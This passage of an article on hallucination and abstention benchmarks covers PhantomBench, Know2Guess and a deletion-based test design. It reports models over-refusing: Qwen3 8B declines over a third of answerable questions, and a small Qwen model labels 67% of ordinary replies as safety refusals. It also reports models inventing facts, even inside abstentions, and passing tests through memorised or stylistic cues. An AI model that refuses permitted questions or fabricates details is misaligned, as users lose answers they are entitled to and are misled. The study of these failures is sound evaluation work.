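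Artificial Analysis has also included the test in its main ranking, which partly answers the worry that developers ignore hallucination tests. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and declines the rest. Another right answer would add 0.1 points to its overall result (10% of one percentage point). A wrong answer would raise its hallucination rate by 1/40, or 2.5 percentage points, and lower its overall result by 0.125 points. Guessing would therefore raise the model's expected result only if the guess had a better than 56% chance of being right (0.125/0.225).

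### Invented concepts

AA-Omniscience needs a documented answer for every question, and such answers are hard to collect for very obscure subjects. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) instead uses questions about 62,411 things that don't exist. Any definite information a model gives about them is invented, so the tester doesn't need an answer key.

A program made the concepts from real ones. For example, it blended parts of "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to make the term "entermolecule chemistry". It made names of events and organisations by joining a common pattern, such as "Methods in", to a rarer phrase, such as "Intelligent Human". It then searched 3.4 billion documents and discarded every concept it found there. A later web search of a sample suggested that 4.6% of the remaining concepts might exist, but removing them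 did not change the findings.

Models did much better when asked directly whether a concept existed. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash failed to abstain on 6% of questions asking whether an invented term existed, but on 42% of questions asking what the term meant. Asking what a term means presumes that it exists, and the model often accepted this. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, the smaller Gemma 3 12B answered North Tarrytown, New York.

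Jung and Gonen tested whether this predicts behaviour on real subjects by comparing invented concepts with rare ones, which appeared at most 15 times in the documents, and common ones, which appeared at least 500 times. They calculated abstention rates for each combination of eight models, four types of question and two sets of concepts, giving 64 comparisons. The rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with those for rare concepts, but only 0.31 with those for common ones.

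A model that is cautious about everything will decline both invented and rare concepts, so general caution probably explains some of the correlation. Caution can't easily explain all of it, because it should also have produced a strong correlation with common concepts. Jung and Gonen compared only how often models declined and did not check whether their answers about rare concepts were right, so the result doesn't show that PhantomBench predicts how often models invent facts about real things.

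Some models that declined most often on invented concepts also declined more often on common ones. A correct abstention could still contain false information. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found invented or incorrect claims in 11 of them. For example, one model wrote that the Delta Air train crash was not widely known, then described a collision at Los Angeles airport.

In the same results, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B invented information less often at medium reasoning effort than at low effort, so more reasoning doesn't always reduce abstention. Jung and Gonen also noticed that chatbots with web search often abstained correctly, probably because the search found nothing. Empty results helped CO-OP too, but a search for a rare real term will usually return a few pages, and the model may still misdescribe the term.

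### Clues in the questions and leaked answers

If all the unanswerable questions in a test look alike, a model can pass by recognising their style. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked its test for this problem. The test has 960 answerable questions from five public datasets and 240 with no supported answer. Some of the 240 name invented people, prizes or records, and others leave out a necessary detail, such as which of two identical folders somebody moved.

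The team trained a simple classifier on 120 of the questions, using only the words and strings of letters in each one. On the remaining 1,080, it gave a randomly chosen unanswerable question a higher score than a randomly chosen answerable one 98% of the time. Words such as "observatory", "composer" and "festival" suggested that a question was unanswerable. A language model could have used the same clues, so a high abstention score on this test is weak evidence that a model can recognize the limits of its knowledge.

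Meng and colleagues tested nine open models, four of which appear below.

| Model | Answerable questions answered correctly | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 48% | 6% | 92% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 44% | 4% | 94% |
| Qwen3 8B | 34% | 36% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 0.1% | 11% |

Qwen3 8B declined every unanswerable question, but it also declined over a third of the answerable ones. It would not have answered all of those correctly. Llama 3 8B almost never declined, but a shorter version of the instructions raised its abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 11% to 73% and lowered its accuracy on answerable ones by only 4 points.

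The test also distinguishes "I don't know" from refusing on safety grounds. The smallest Qwen model labelled 67% of its replies as safety refusals, although the questions were ordinary. A test that counted every non-answer as an abstention would have rewarded this mistake.

A test can also be contaminated, meaning that its questions and answers have got into a model's training data. The model can then recall answers it would not otherwise know. In an abstention test, it might also learn to decline the published unanswerable questions without becoming more cautious about new ones. Meng and colleagues rated each answerable question as low, medium or high risk for contamination, based on signs such as how well known its subject was. They then compared accuracy on low-risk and high-risk questions of the same kind.

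Only ten questions per group could be matched closely, so each question counted for ten percentage points. With looser matching, the results depended on how the groups were matched. Mistral's accuracy was 9 points higher on high-risk questions when the groups were matched by subject, and 42 points higher when they were matched by test section. The experiment therefore can't show whether contamination affected the scores.

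Keeping some questions private gives a clearer check for memorisation. Artificial Analysis publishes part of its test and withholds the rest. Models that had memorised the published questions should score higher on them, but across 86 models the average score was 0.2 points lower on the published questions than on the private ones. Meng and colleagues recommend a public set alongside a hidden one that testers regularly refresh with recent material. PhantomBench's program can also generate new concepts once the old ones have spread online.

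### Deleting known facts

Database researchers built GrailQAbility by deleting parts of a knowledge base, so the same question could be answerable with one version and unanswerable with another. The wording of such a question gives no clue to whether it can be answered. A tester can make similar deletions from the documents given to a language model.

Suppose the small college's handbook says that Moreau teaches Chemistry. The tester prepares three more versions and asks "Who teaches Chemistry?" with each.

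| Handbook | Right reply |
|---|---|
| Names Moreau as the Chemistry teacher | Moreau |
| Omits that sentence | The handbook doesn't say |
| States that the post is vacant | Nobody teaches it at present |
| States that the college doesn't offer Chemistry | There is no Chemistry course |

The question is identical each time, so its wording can't reveal whether to answer. The college is invented, so the model can't have learned who the teacher is from its training. The handbook versions should be about the same length, so that length isn't a clue, as it is in AbstentionBench's pairs.

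The marker should check both the decision to abstain and the reason for it. "I don't know" is a poor reply to the last two versions, because the handbook contains something more useful. In GrailQAbility, systems often returned "no answer" correctly after running the wrong query, and a language model can likewise abstain for a bad reason. The marker should also check the rest of the reply for invented details, like those Jung and Gonen found in abstentions.

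The tester can then repeat the questions with different stated penalties, to see whether the model adjusts to them, and once with no stated penalty, to see what it does by default. The tester also needs to try several wordings of the instructions, given how much one change affected Llama 3 8B. The results should show right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately for answerable and unanswerable questions, so that readers can apply the penalty that suits their own use.

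This method tests whether a model can recognise a gap in its documents. A tester can't delete one fact from a language model's parameters in the same way. To test for gaps in its memory, the tester must first question the model repeatedly, as Cheng and colleagues did, to tell whether "I don't know" is an honest report or over-abstention.
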